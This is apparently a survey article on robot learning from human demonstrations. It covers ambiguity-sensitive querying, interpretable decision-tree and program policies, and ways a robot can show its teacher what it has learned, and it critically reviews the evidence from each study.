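Language models can name features with little effort from the user. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), a language model proposes features that might explain the demonstrations, and inverse reinforcement learning assigns them weights. The two steps alternate, so the model can propose new features when the current ones don't explain the demonstrations well enough. Peng and colleagues report that, on both simulated and real robots, the method learned reward functions from a small number of demonstrations and that these worked in new situations. A language model could easily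 suggest keeping hot coffee away from a cat, but it is less likely to suggest a concern specific to one household, such as protecting a chipped bowl that belonged to someone's grandmother.

### Unimportant or merely unattended

Having the right list of features still isn't enough if the demonstrations say little about some of them. A person who is concentrating on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at 10 centimetres on one trip and 55 on the next. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replace the single β with one for each feature:

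P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(path))

Here φᵢ is the path's value for feature i, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how reliably the demonstrations reflect that. As with a single β, only the product βᵢ · θᵢ affects behaviour. At the coffee table, with β = 1 for the length of the path, three people would behave like this:

| Person | θ for crossing the laptop | β for the laptop | Chance of the short path |
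|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Minds, but isn't attending to it | −3 | 0 | 73% |
| Minds and attends to it | −3 | 1 | 12% |

The first two people produce the same data however often they carry the cup, so the robot can't tell them apart by watching alone. With Merker and colleagues' method, *Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying*, the robot identifies the features in doubt and asks about them.

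The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. For laptop distances of 10, 35, 20 and 55 centimetres, the variance is 383. Some features vary more than others even when people attend to them, so the robot compares each feature's variance with two reference distributions, one from simulated people who attend to the feature and one from simulated people who ignore it. Merker and colleagues build these distributions by simulating a demonstrator for every possible combination of attended features.

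If a variance of 383 is ten times as likely among people who ignore the laptop as among those who attend to it, a robot that started at even odds becomes 91% sure that this person was ignoring it. The full method does this calculation for every set of features that might be in doubt and picks the most probable set. Four features give 16 sets and eight give 256, so a language model (GPT-5.2 in the experiments) first removes features that seem irrelevant to the task.

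The robot then names the doubtful feature and asks the person to demonstrate the task again while focusing on it. It learns one set of weights from both groups of demonstrations. For the old group, it gives the doubtful feature a low β and the others a high one, and for the new group it does the reverse. So the robot doesn't treat the early trips near the laptop as evidence that the person doesn't care about the laptop, and if the person tilts the cup while concentrating on the laptop, it doesn't conclude that tilting is fine.

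In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations in which a simulated teacher neglected one or two features, then up to five new demonstrations. It learned better reward functions by asking about the features it had identified than by asking about random ones, though the size of the advantage varied when two features were neglected. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot already performed well before it asked anything, because attending to the other features happened to produce good heights. These tests favour the method, since the simulated teachers followed the same formula the robot used to interpret them.

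The variance test also depends on people behaving inconsistently. Someone with a tremor who always takes the short path over the laptop shows almost no variation, so the robot would conclude that they were attending to the laptop and wouldn't ask. The language model is instructed to keep only features that "a typical human" would consider necessary and to reject doubtful ones, so the robot would never ask about the grandmother's bowl.

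### Naming the feature to real teachers

Merker and colleagues tested the robot's requests for new demonstrations with 12 people, who guided a real arm carrying a mug. They told all participants beforehand that the mug should stay upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. The robot then asked for demonstrations in three ways: with no guidance, after performing the movement it currently rated best, or with an explanation that named the feature it was uncertain about. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features under each type of request, for a total of 216.

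The researchers added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the robot's choice of paths improved. On their scale, 1 is the difference between the worst available path and the best.

| Measure | No guidance | After watching the robot | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in normalised reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
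| Length of a demonstration | 17.3 s | 14.6 s | 16.6 s |
| People who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Only the explanation led to an improvement, and its advantage over each alternative was statistically significant. But most of the measured gain came from weighting the demonstrations with special values of β, which the researchers applied only to those that followed an explanation. Without these values, the result with explanations fell to −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers used them in all three conditions, explanations still came out slightly ahead, but the differences were no longer significant.

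Merker and colleagues defend the original comparison by arguing that a robot shouldn't assume that people attended to a feature unless it asked them to. Their data partly support this. After the robot gave an explanation, nearly everyone said they had emphasised the feature it named, whereas people who had watched the robot often misjudged what it had got wrong. People also became less consistent about the features the robot hadn't named, as one would expect if their attention had shifted. This is good evidence that an explanation changes what teachers concentrate on, but weaker evidence that it makes their demonstrations more informative.

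One reason may be that participants understood the request in two ways. When they were told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some showed it how close it could safely go, and others moved as far away as they could. On average, participants kept about the same distance from the laptop as people without guidance.

Contrary to two further predictions by the researchers, explanations did not significantly reduce workload and were not people's favourite. One possible reason for the workload result is that people had to move the same arm through the same task each time. Some people liked having one thing to focus on, while others found it easier to repair a movement they had just seen. One said that knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more".

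The improvement of 0.021 is about 2% of the available range. Participants rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average, so it is unclear how people new to robots would do. Because the explanations always named the right feature, the study also doesn't show what happens when the robot names the wrong one and misdirects its teacher.

The study also couldn't show whether the method distinguishes a feature that doesn't matter to a person from one they weren't paying attention to, since the researchers had told everyone that all four features mattered. At home, a person who doesn't mind coffee being carried over the laptop might still steer away from the laptop if a robot asked them to focus on that feature, and the robot would then learn a preference they don't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should first ask whether the feature matters at all, and request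 demonstrations only if the person says yes.

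## Policies that people can read and change

A robot that has the right features can still use them badly, so its user needs a way to find the fault. An *interpretable policy* helps because its structure shows how it turns observations into actions. Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, contrast such policies with explanations of an opaque neural network. An explanation may be inaccurate or hold only in some situations, whereas a small decision tree is the rule that the robot follows, in a form people can read.

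Engineers sometimes train a neural network and then fit a decision tree to imitate it. The tree is the robot's policy if the robot runs it, but if the robot keeps running the network, the tree is only an explanation and may give a different action from the network's in the situation that matters most.

### Finding and fixing a fault

Suppose a robot has learned to carry coffee from demonstrations in which the laptop always stood to the right of the arm's path. Its policy is a decision tree with three lines:

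1. If the cup tilts by more than 10 degrees, level it.
2. Otherwise, if the cup is within 30 centimetres of the laptop, move left.
3. Otherwise, move toward the person.

The second line has the same fault as the arm that always swung left, which was safe only while the laptop stayed on the right. A user who reads the tree can see the fault before the robot spills anything.

Gombolay suggests that users could repair such trees by editing them through an interface, or by replacing or adding to the demonstrations that taught the robot the wrong thing. In this example, the user could rewrite the second line, or move the laptop to the left and demonstrate again.

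The obvious edit, "move away from the laptop", creates a new fault. If the laptop is directly between the cup and the person, the arm will repeatedly advance until it is 30 centimetres from the laptop and then back off, never delivering the coffee. A better edit splits the line in two, so that the arm moves left if the laptop is on its right and otherwise moves right. Each line of the bad edit is easy to understand, but the fault appears only when someone follows the tree through several steps, so users should try out a policy even if they can read it.

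### Training a tree with soft tests

Neural networks learn by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each of the network's numbers would affect the result, then shifts each number slightly in the direction that improves the result. This doesn't work for a test such as "is the cup within 30 centimetres of the laptop?" Changing 30 to 30.1 usually doesn't change any action, so the calculated effect is zero. When it does change an action, the action flips abruptly. In both cases, the calculation doesn't show which way to move the threshold.

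A *differentiable decision tree* replaces each hard test with a soft one:

y = σ(α(w · x − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the list of features, w their weights, b the threshold and α the steepness of the test. The answer y lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of the "yes" branch. The tree mixes the actions at its leaves, the ends of its branches, according to the branch weights. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, brought such trees to reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards.

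Suppose one test determines whether the arm takes a detour, based on closeness to the laptop and closeness to a sleeping cat, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their weights are 2 and 1.8, with b = 1.5 and α = 5. When both features are at 0.5, y = σ(5 × (1 + 0.9 − 1.5)) = 0.88, which strongly favors the detour. Lowering b to 1.4 would raise y to 0.92, and this small change in y gives the algorithm the information it needs.

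A test that mixes features and gives partial answers is hard to read, so Silva and colleagues *harden* the tree after training. At each test, they keep only the feature with the largest weight and make the answer yes or no. At each leaf, they keep only the most likely action. In the example, the laptop has the larger weight, so the test becomes "is closeness to the laptop above 0.75?" At a closeness of 0.5, the arm now goes straight on. The policy also no longer takes the cat into account. A cup right above the cat and far from the laptop gave y = 0.82 before hardening, but now the arm carries the coffee over the cat.

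The loss varied greatly across the four tasks Silva and colleagues tried. The table gives average scores, where higher is better. The last column gives the scores of an ordinary tree fitted to the best policy's recorded actions.

| Task | Neural network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Tree fitted to recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar Lander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88.0 | −280.9 |
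| Following wildfires with drones | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| A StarCraft II battle | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

Hardening barely affected performance on the pole task but severely hurt it on the lander task. The hardened wildfire tree still did much better than the neural network. It checks distances to the north and west and moves the drones in those directions, because the simulated fires always spread from the southeast. A firefighter who read the tree would know not to trust it with a fire that spread another way.

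The learning algorithm also matters. For a tree with a single test in a task with four positions, Silva and colleagues found five thresholds at which Q-learning's updates cancel out. Only one was correct, so learning could stall at a wrong threshold. *Policy gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, had only one such threshold, very close to the correct one. This example is tiny, but it explains why the researchers used a policy gradient method for the larger tasks.

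### Keeping the tests hard during training

Paleja and colleagues avoid the loss from hardening by training the tree in its readable form. Whenever the robot acts, each test uses one feature and answers yes or no. The algorithm borrows the gradient of the soft test only when it updates the tree. It does this with the *straight-through trick*:

answer = hard answer + soft answer − (soft answer, treated as a constant)

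If the hard answer is 1 and the soft answer is 0.95, the sum is 1 + 0.95 − 0.95 = 1, so the robot acts on the hard answer. It therefore collects rewards during training with the same tree that a user will read. The 1 and the subtracted 0.95 are treated as constants, so the sum has the gradient of the soft answer.

Robot arms and cars need continuous actions, such as a steering angle, so each leaf of these trees contains a short formula. On one branch of a Lunar Lander tree, for example, the thrust of the side engine is 9.8 times the lander's angle minus 0.5. The designer sets how many features each formula may use. In the table, the trees trained with hard tests use two features per formula. The imitating tree learned from the largest neural network with DAgger, in which a teacher labels the learner's own attempts.

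| Task | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening | Tree trained with hard tests | Ordinary tree imitating the network | Largest neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 5 | 1,000 | 777 | 1,000 |
| Lunar Lander | 226 | −452 | 258 | 185 | 299 |
| Keeping in lane | 465 | −43,526 | 459 | 395 | 478 |
| Single-lane ring road | 121 | 68 | 122 | 122 | 122 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 1,248 | 665 | 1,280 | 1,249 | 1,012 |
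| Figure-of-eight road | 1,033 | 323 | 1,089 | 1,114 | 1,104 |

The trees trained with hard tests contain between 29 and 205 numbers, while the largest networks contain more than 67,000. Paleja and colleagues claim that their trees beat neural networks by up to 33%. That figure comes from the multi-lane ring road and is an average over three networks, two of which did badly. The tree beat the best of the three, which scored 1,240, by 3%.

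The imitating trees did better than the paper's emphasis suggests. They performed best on the figure-of-eight road and came close to the best result on both ring roads, but they require training a good neural network first. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DTPO, a method that needs neither the network nor the soft tests. It improves an ordinary tree step by step with the techniques that statisticians use to fit trees to data. DTPO performed about as well as VIPER, an established method for training trees to imitate networks.

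### One tree for several teachers

Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, adapted soft trees to teachers with different strategies. Their *personalised neural tree* takes the features of the situation and an embedding of the teacher, like the one in MIND MELD, as input. When a new person starts teaching, the robot keeps the tree fixed and updates only that person's embedding after each decision it observes. The researchers harden the tree at the end.

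The researchers measured how often the tree correctly predicted a person's next action. Hardening changed the accuracy from 97.3% to 96.1% in a simple artificial task and from 96.1% to 99.7% in a simulated scheduling problem. In a task about where a taxi driver should go for passengers, it cut accuracy from 88.2% to 77.7%. That was one percentage point above the best competing method's 76.7%, a lead smaller than the reported margin of error. The taxi task also favoured trees, because the researchers generated its training data from 70 decision trees that people had written.

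The hardened tree is not entirely readable either. Some of its tests may use the embedding, and a user would not know what "is the second number in this person's embedding above 0.4?" means. The robot still needs the unhardened network to work out a new person's embedding.

### A program written from the user's instructions

Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026), in *InterPReT*, let users shape the policy in ordinary language from the start. The user gives instructions, such as "slow down before turns", and demonstrates the task. A language model turns the instructions into a small program, and the demonstrations set the numbers in it:

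1. The language model lists the features that the instructions involve.
2. It writes an English paragraph on how the policy should use them, filling any gaps from general knowledge.
3. It plans which quantities depend on which others, and whether each should rise or fall with them.
4. It writes the program, with a rough starting value for every weight.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the program's actions are as close as possible to the demonstrated ones.
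6. The user reads the English paragraph, watches the policy from any starting point, and adds or removes instructions and demonstrations.

The program is *sparse*, meaning that each quantity depends on only a few others. A program that holds a steady speed might set the accelerator to *k* × (desired speed − current speed). With *k* = 0.01, a desired speed of 60 and a current speed of 40, the accelerator is at 0.2. At the coffee table, "slow down near the laptop" could become a formula in which the arm's speed depends only on its distance from the laptop. The demonstrations would then determine how much the arm slows down, but the arm couldn't learn from them to slow down for a harmless cup that happened to be nearby.

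The researchers tested InterPReT with 34 people aged 18 to 44, of whom 29 had little or no experience of developing AI. Each person taught a simulated racing car by driving it with a gamepad. Half used InterPReT, and the other half trained a standard neural network with demonstrations alone. People could give as many demonstrations as they liked.

| Average per person | InterPReT | Neural network |
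|---|---|---|
| Car's speed on the training track | 51.5 | 49.6 |
| Demonstration data used | 5,455 | 9,699 |
| Usability score | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Time taken | 35.9 min | 28.5 min |

Zhu and colleagues describe the second row as numbers of demonstrations, but the figures are plausible only as numbers of time steps in the recorded driving. At the simulator's 25 steps per second, they would come to about 3.6 and 6.5 minutes.

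InterPReT's main advantage appeared when conditions changed. Its cars were faster by 8.1 on new tracks, by 8.5 from awkward starting positions and by 11.0 when the researchers added noise to the controls. All three differences were statistically significant, though the uncertainty was large. On new tracks, for instance, the true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 14.4. People who used InterPReT did not notice this advantage, and rated their car more highly on the training track but not significantly more highly on new ones.

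The usability result suggests that having to express driving advice in words did not discourage people. They took seven minutes longer on average, but the difference was not statistically significant with 17 people per group.

To find out which parts of the method helped, the researchers reused the InterPReT group's data with two reduced versions. One used a program that the language model wrote without instructions, and the other fed features based on the instructions into a neural network. Both did worse than the full method in every condition, so the instructions and the sparse structure each seem to help. The comparison somewhat favours the full method, because people had chosen their demonstrations while using it.

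The study provides less evidence about the value of reading a policy, because everyone in the InterPReT group saw the English summary and there was no comparison with people who taught without it. Some participants did use the summary. One read that the car slowed down for sharp corners, which the program marked with a variable called "border", and then wrote an instruction that used the same variable to define a straight road.

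The summary also leaves out most of what the robot learns from the demonstrations. The language model writes the summary before training, so it describes the program's structure and a few constants but not the fitted weights. A user can read that steering depends on the direction of the road, but not how strongly, or whether training has reversed the effect. The program itself is an interpretable policy, but most end-users can't read code, and the summary they get instead is closer to an explanation.

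The greatest limitation for assistive robots is the input. Participants saw a picture of the track, but the program received the car's speed, its heading, and measurements of the road ahead. A robot in a kitchen would first need other software to turn camera images into quantities like these. InterPReT also can't do better than its teacher. If someone says "go fast" but drives slowly, the program treats the slow speed as fast.

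Language models can help write the reward function instead of the policy. ELEMENTAL, which Letian Chen, Nina Moorman and Gombolay published in 2025, combines demonstrations with vision-language models to design rewards for robots. A readable reward function shows what the robot is trying to achieve, so a user could correct the weight it gives to the laptop once and the robot could replan for any table. But it doesn't show how the robot will move, which may depend on a neural network that nobody can read. Reading the reward function is therefore better for checking value alignment, while reading the policy is better for checking behaviour alignment.

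### Whether readability costs performance

In Lunar Lander, the most readable trees scored lower than less readable ones. The trees that Paleja and colleagues trained with eight leaves and one feature per formula averaged 190 points, just short of the 200 that count as a successful landing. The researchers print this kind of tree to show how readable their policies are. The average rose to 258 with two features per formula and to 301 with all eight, slightly above the largest neural network. The trees matched the network only with these eight-feature formulas, which few end-users would want to read.

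On other tasks, the trees lost almost no performance. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), an extended version of the same work, tested them on a simulated stretch of motorway in Michigan. A tree with four leaves and 49 numbers scored 911, against 907 for the best neural network, and made no unsafe lane changes in ten runs. A simpler tree with 33 numbers scored 859 and made 30 unsafe lane changes, so a policy that is very easy to read can still drive badly. In the 2024 study of DTPO, a tree method beat the neural networks in four of the 17 environments.

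Almost all this evidence comes from tasks where someone had already reduced the world to a short list of named measurements. The motorway policies took 19 numbers as input, and Silva and colleagues replaced the StarCraft screen with 37 numbers. A decision tree that tested single pixels of a camera image would be no easier to understand than a neural network.

Complex tasks can also make trees too large to read. Suppose the arm should take the detour whenever closeness to the laptop and closeness to the cat add up to more than 1. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this rule with a series of separate thresholds, each of which adds another test. Some of the ordinary trees that Paleja and colleagues fitted had 256 leaves. The researchers acknowledge that end-users will find large trees difficult to interpret.

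A large tree still has some advantages over a neural network. In a balanced tree with 256 leaves, each decision passes through only eight tests, so a user can find out why the arm did something even if they can't foresee everything it might do. Each leaf applies to a known range of every feature, so a program can also check every leaf to confirm, for example, that the arm never moves fast when a person is within 20 centimetres. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of tests times the number of features, whereas no known method for checking neural networks is fast in every case. But checking the leaves covers only one action at a time, so it would not have caught the arm that kept backing away from the laptop.

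Better features can also keep a tree small. A feature that measures closeness to anything hot coffee could harm would replace the staircase with one test.

People can follow small decision trees. Three studies asked people to work out by hand what a policy would do. Silva and colleagues tested 15 people, Paleja and colleagues tested 20 in their scheduling study, and *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* tested 34. In all three, people were faster with trees than with neural networks and found the trees easier to understand. The 34 people did about as well with the tree written out as a paragraph. But nobody would normally check a neural network by doing its arithmetic, and none of the studies asked people to find or repair a fault.

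### Looking inside large robot models

Much of robot learning has moved toward policies that nobody can read, such as *vision-language-action models*. These are neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. They don't need a hand-made list of features, which is a great advantage in a cluttered kitchen, but they often have billions of parameters.

Engineers can still look for patterns inside such a network, using methods developed for language models. Suppose an engineer records the network's internal activity while the arm carries cups high above a table and again while it carries them low, averages each set of recordings, and subtracts the high average from the low one. The difference may be a *direction* that represents height. Adding some of this difference to the network's activity during a delivery may lower the cup without retraining.

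This is a little like editing a threshold in a tree, but much less precise. If the arm also moved more slowly in the low recordings, the direction may represent speed as well, and using it may slow the arm down. The engineer also finds only what they look for, so a direction for height would not reveal that the network always swings the arm left when a laptop is in view. These methods can explain and adjust parts of an opaque policy, but they don't make it interpretable. Having a model write out its plan in words doesn't either, since the plan can look right while the movement goes wrong.

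A designer could combine the two approaches by using a large network to recognise objects and a short tree or program to choose the actions. Zhu and colleagues propose something similar for moving InterPReT from the simulator to real robots. The user could read how the robot uses its distance from the laptop, but not how it recognises a laptop. If the network mistook a closed laptop for a tray, the arm would carry the coffee over it, and the user would find nothing wrong with the tree.

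## Telling the teacher what the robot has learned

A teacher who misjudges what a robot has understood will give it the wrong next lesson. Suppose a robot arm has learned to swing left after lifting a cup, but its user thinks it has learned to avoid a laptop. The user stops teaching, although the arm still needs a demonstration with the laptop on the other side. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues) describes this as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. A robot can narrow the gap *implicitly*, by letting the person see its behaviour while they teach it, or *explicitly*, by signalling what it has learned. For example, a robot that assembles chairs could highlight on a screen where it expects to put a leg.

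Users both overestimate and underestimate what robots can do. In *A Framework for Robot Programming in Cobotic Environments* (2018), 11 people taught a Baxter robot by demonstration. Some made sweeping assumptions about its abilities, while those who knew nothing about automated planning did not expect it to solve a problem it then solved. The paper's remedy is to have the robot repeat the learned task in a new setting while the user watches. In *Evaluating Methods for End-User Creation of Robot Task Plans* (2018), people using two of the four programming tools often couldn't predict what the robot would do, and they programmed it less effectively than people using the other two.

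### What people read into a learning robot

People are better at seeing that a robot is improving than at seeing how. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025), the same 34 people who had explained how they would help a cleaning robot and a robot that pushed medication also estimated how much of the task each robot had learned at each stage. Their estimates rose over time, and they correctly noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead of the other early on and behind it later.

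They described what was happening inside the robots in much more human terms, referring to goals, knowledge, decisions and ways of learning. Only eight statements mentioned machine learning. One person thought the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants", but it used simple Q-learning, which doesn't represent quadrants. In an earlier round of interviews, an observer thought a similar robot wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward function didn't include safety. A teacher who believed this might not teach the robot about safety.

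People also think robots are learning when they aren't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) uses 20 studies to compare when robots learned with when their teachers thought they did. Some robots followed a script, looked at the right objects or responded to the teacher, but learned nothing during the lesson. The people teaching them still exaggerated their own movements and changed their timing to help.

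A misleading cue can still improve the teaching. In one of the reviewed studies, a robot learned only after all the demonstrations had ended. When it moved to a new position between demonstrations, people gave it more varied examples than when it stayed still, and it learned more from them. The movement was an accurate cue to what the robot needed, even if it also wrongly suggested that the robot was already learning. Dallas and colleagues drew their 20 studies from the reference list of a single paper, and several of their conclusions depend on two or three experiments.

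### Watching the robot fail

The most obvious way to find out what a robot has learned is to let it try. Gopalan, Moorman and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Result for Learning from Demonstration*, tested whether this helps people teach a task with several steps. Participants guided a robot arm to mix sand, lime and manure for potted plants. They could record the whole mixture as one movement or divide it into named steps that the robot could reuse. The way they divided it determined what the robot could do later:

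| What the person recorded as one step | What the robot could then make | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The whole mixture | only that mixture | 3 of 10 |
| Picking up and pouring one scoop | any mixture, if the pots stayed in place | 7 of 10 |
| Picking up, and pouring separately | any mixture, wherever the pots stood | 10 of 10 |

The middle row is the natural way to describe the task, but if someone moves the sand, the robot scoops at the old spot and pours nothing into the bowl. When picking up the sand is a separate step, its goal is to have sand in the scoop, so the robot can look for the sand first.

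In the first experiment, only 10 of 28 people divided the task without guidance. After reading instructions that used cooking eggs as an example, 24 divided it, but only 7 did so finely enough to handle moved pots.

The second experiment compared three kinds of help. All 24 participants first taught without any. Half then watched a video of an expert teaching a related task, which was to touch blocks in a set order. The other half read illustrated instructions and watched the robot act on their own earlier teaching after the researchers had moved the bowl and the sand. Finally, everyone watched an expert teach part of the soil task itself. The number of people who divided the task finely enough was:

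- 3 of 12 after the video of the related task;
- 7 of 12 after the instructions and the robot's attempt;
- 24 of 24 after the video of the soil task.

People who read instructions and watched the robot's attempt divided the task significantly better than they had without help. Gombolay, who co-wrote the study, has claimed that people who troubleshoot from the robot's attempts alone can get worse at teaching. The results don't show this, because no group learned from the attempts alone. The researchers had also scripted the attempts to be informative, and a real robot's failure may be harder to interpret.

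Five of the 12 people who saw their robot fail still couldn't work out how to fix their teaching. Only a video of an expert teaching the same task helped everyone, and nobody can film one for every task that a household might want. The video also came last, so practice may explain some of its success. A failed scoop shows that something is wrong, but a person can't tell what it is without knowing how the robot represents a step.

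Training in how to teach may work better than help with a single task. In a follow-up, Moorman, Singh and colleagues again found that people struggled without instruction. They developed a series of training tasks that got people to divide their demonstrations into reusable steps.

### Examples that reveal a reward function

A robot can also choose which tasks to show its teacher. An arm that carries coffee across an empty table moves the same way whether or not it has learned to protect laptops. To show what it has learned, it needs to make a delivery where protecting a laptop would change its path.

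Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, sets out the standard way of finding such examples. Whenever the robot follows its best policy, an observer can infer that

w · (μ_shown − μ_other) ≥ 0

Here w is the list of weights in the robot's reward function, μ_shown the feature totals of the path it took, and μ_other those of a path it could have taken. Each example therefore rules out some weights. Suppose the direct path is 1 metre long, and the arm has learned a penalty for crossing the laptop, measured in metres of extra travel. Its user doesn't know the penalty and sees three deliveries:

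| Length of the detour | Path the arm takes | What the penalty must be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | round the laptop | at least 1 |
| 4 m | over the laptop | at most 3 |
| 3 m | round the laptop | at least 2 |

After three well-chosen deliveries, the user can tell that the penalty is between 2 and 3. A hundred deliveries with a 2-metre detour would have shown only that it is at least 1.

This is inverse reinforcement learning with the roles reversed, and it raises the same question about how people reason. Huang, Held and colleagues proposed the approach in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) and argued that people won't do this calculation exactly. They compared several models of approximate reasoning in a driving simulation. With some of these models, the car chose examples that made people better at predicting what it would do in new situations. Lee (2024) adds that an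 example can be informative in theory and still be too hard for a person to learn from. In the table above, for example, the third delivery is useful only to someone who remembers the first two.

People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a good example. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) therefore adds tests. Its robot delivers packages and weighs the length of a route against the cost of driving through mud. It teaches in a loop:

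1. The robot shows a few deliveries that reveal one trade-off.
2. It shows a new map and asks the person to predict the route.
3. If the prediction is wrong, it shows the correct route beside the person's.
4. It uses the answer to update its estimate of what the person believes, and chooses the next examples to correct any mistake.

Narayan tested whether mistakes could make this loop more effective. In mathematics lessons, pupils who find and correct someone else's error often remember the method better later. Thirty-nine people learned how two simulated robots behaved. One group only predicted routes, another also explained their predictions, and a third had to find the fault in a wrong route, correct it and explain both. The wrong routes were common mistakes from earlier studies, such as cutting through mud when the robot would have gone round. Thirty participants took a second test about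 a day later.

None of Narayan's six hypotheses held. The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the robots, how much they thought they had learned or how taxing they found it. According to the abstract, finding errors and explaining predictions improved people's memory of the policy, but this is only a trend. Those two groups improved slightly between the tests while the first group got slightly worse, and differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers). The trend is even less reliable because five of the 13 people who had only explained their predictions didn't return for the second test.

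The explanations themselves were more informative. Of the 25 people who gave them, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, as inverse reinforcement learning assumes, and they generally predicted the robots' behaviour better than the others did. Only two mainly copied what they had seen. But the researchers had replaced mud and charging stations with coloured shapes, so people couldn't rely on common sense. At a real table, someone may assume that a robot protects laptops because any sensible person would.

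### Stating the reward and coaching the teacher

If the reward function is short, the robot could state it. Sanneman and Shah compared several ways of doing so in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations with Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). Stating the weights directly helped people understand the reward function whether it had few features or many. But people found the full information more demanding and understood less as the number of features grew. When there were many features, summaries that grouped them reduced the workload and worked better than most alternatives.

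For the coffee arm, a trade-off is probably easier to understand than a weight. A user who reads "I will travel up to 2.5 metres further to avoid the laptop" knows what the arm will do, but can't interpret "laptop: −2.5" without the other weights. However, a summary like "I avoid fragile objects" can sound reassuring while hiding the fault the user needs to find, such as the robot counting the laptop as fragile but the grandmother's bowl as an ordinary dish.

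All these methods tell the teacher about the robot. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay (2023), in *Reciprocal MIND MELD*, have the robot tell teachers about themselves. The original MIND MELD silently corrected each person's labels. The new version works as follows:

1. As before, the robot learns people's habits from calibration tasks.
2. A second network, the *Embedding Predictor Network*, learns to recognise a person's habits while they demonstrate, without needing to know the right answer.
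3. The robot gives the person feedback on those habits. For example, it could advise someone who over-corrects to turn the wheel less.
4. The person demonstrates again, and the robot learns from the improved demonstration.

In experiments with a driving simulator, the feedback improved people's demonstrations in two respects (p < 0.001). A robot that learned from these demonstrations also did better on new tasks, though the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.045). The robot's performance matters more, because better demonstrations are useful only if the robot learns more from them.

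Coaching has an advantage over silent correction because the teacher can disagree. If the robot tells someone "you are steering too far out" when they are steering widely around a laptop out of nervousness, they could reply that they meant to. But they might defer to the robot and stop showing what they want. A driving task with an agreed goal can't show how often that would happen.

### Whether explanations help

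A user may like an explanation, trust the robot more because of it, understand the robot better, or do the task better with the robot's help. These outcomes are easy to confuse. More trust is an improvement only if the robot is reliable enough to justify it. To measure understanding, a researcher could move a laptop near the robot arm and ask the user what the arm will do next. Asking whether the explanation was clear measures only how clear it seemed to the user.

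Controlled studies have found that these outcomes often don't improve together. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2023) ran one of the broadest comparisons, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, in which 286 people received advice from a computer with one of several types of explanation or none. *Counterfactual* explanations, which state what would have changed the advice, did well, while probability scores did badly. This makes sense for a robot arm carrying coffee, because users can learn which feature matters from "If the laptop were a tray, I would go straight," but "I am 87% sure" gives them nothing to check.

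People don't always prefer the type of explanation that helps them most. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2024), Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues found this when they gave people different types of explanation from a simulated self-driving car. They then had the car adapt its explanations to each person by balancing preference against performance, which improved people's results. This method needs a measure of performance, which is easier to get in a driving task than in a kitchen where only the user knows what went well.

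Reading an explanation also takes attention. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues had people build in Minecraft with a software partner, and showed some of them how the partner made decisions. This information improved people's awareness of the situation. Novices performed better with it, though it took them mental effort to use, while experts performed worse. An experienced user who already knows what the arm will do may gain little from continual explanations.

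Letting people edit what a robot has learned may be more useful than only letting them read it. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Munje and colleagues (2024) tested this with 50 people playing the soup-making game Overcooked. Teams improved more over repeated games when people could edit their partner's decision tree than when they could only read it. But partners controlled by neural networks did better than the readable ones, and a simple hand-written rule for cooperating beat every learned partner. The study supports giving users control, but not the claim that readable partners are better.

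The effect also depends on who reads the explanation. *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neurology Decision Support* (2024) compared 81 neurology professionals with 284 members of the general public. The neurology group found decision trees more explanatory than the public did. The type of explanation did not predict performance. More experience in neurology, combined with a stronger impression that the system's output had been explained, was associated with worse performance. One possible reason is that a convincing explanation makes experts less likely to question bad advice.

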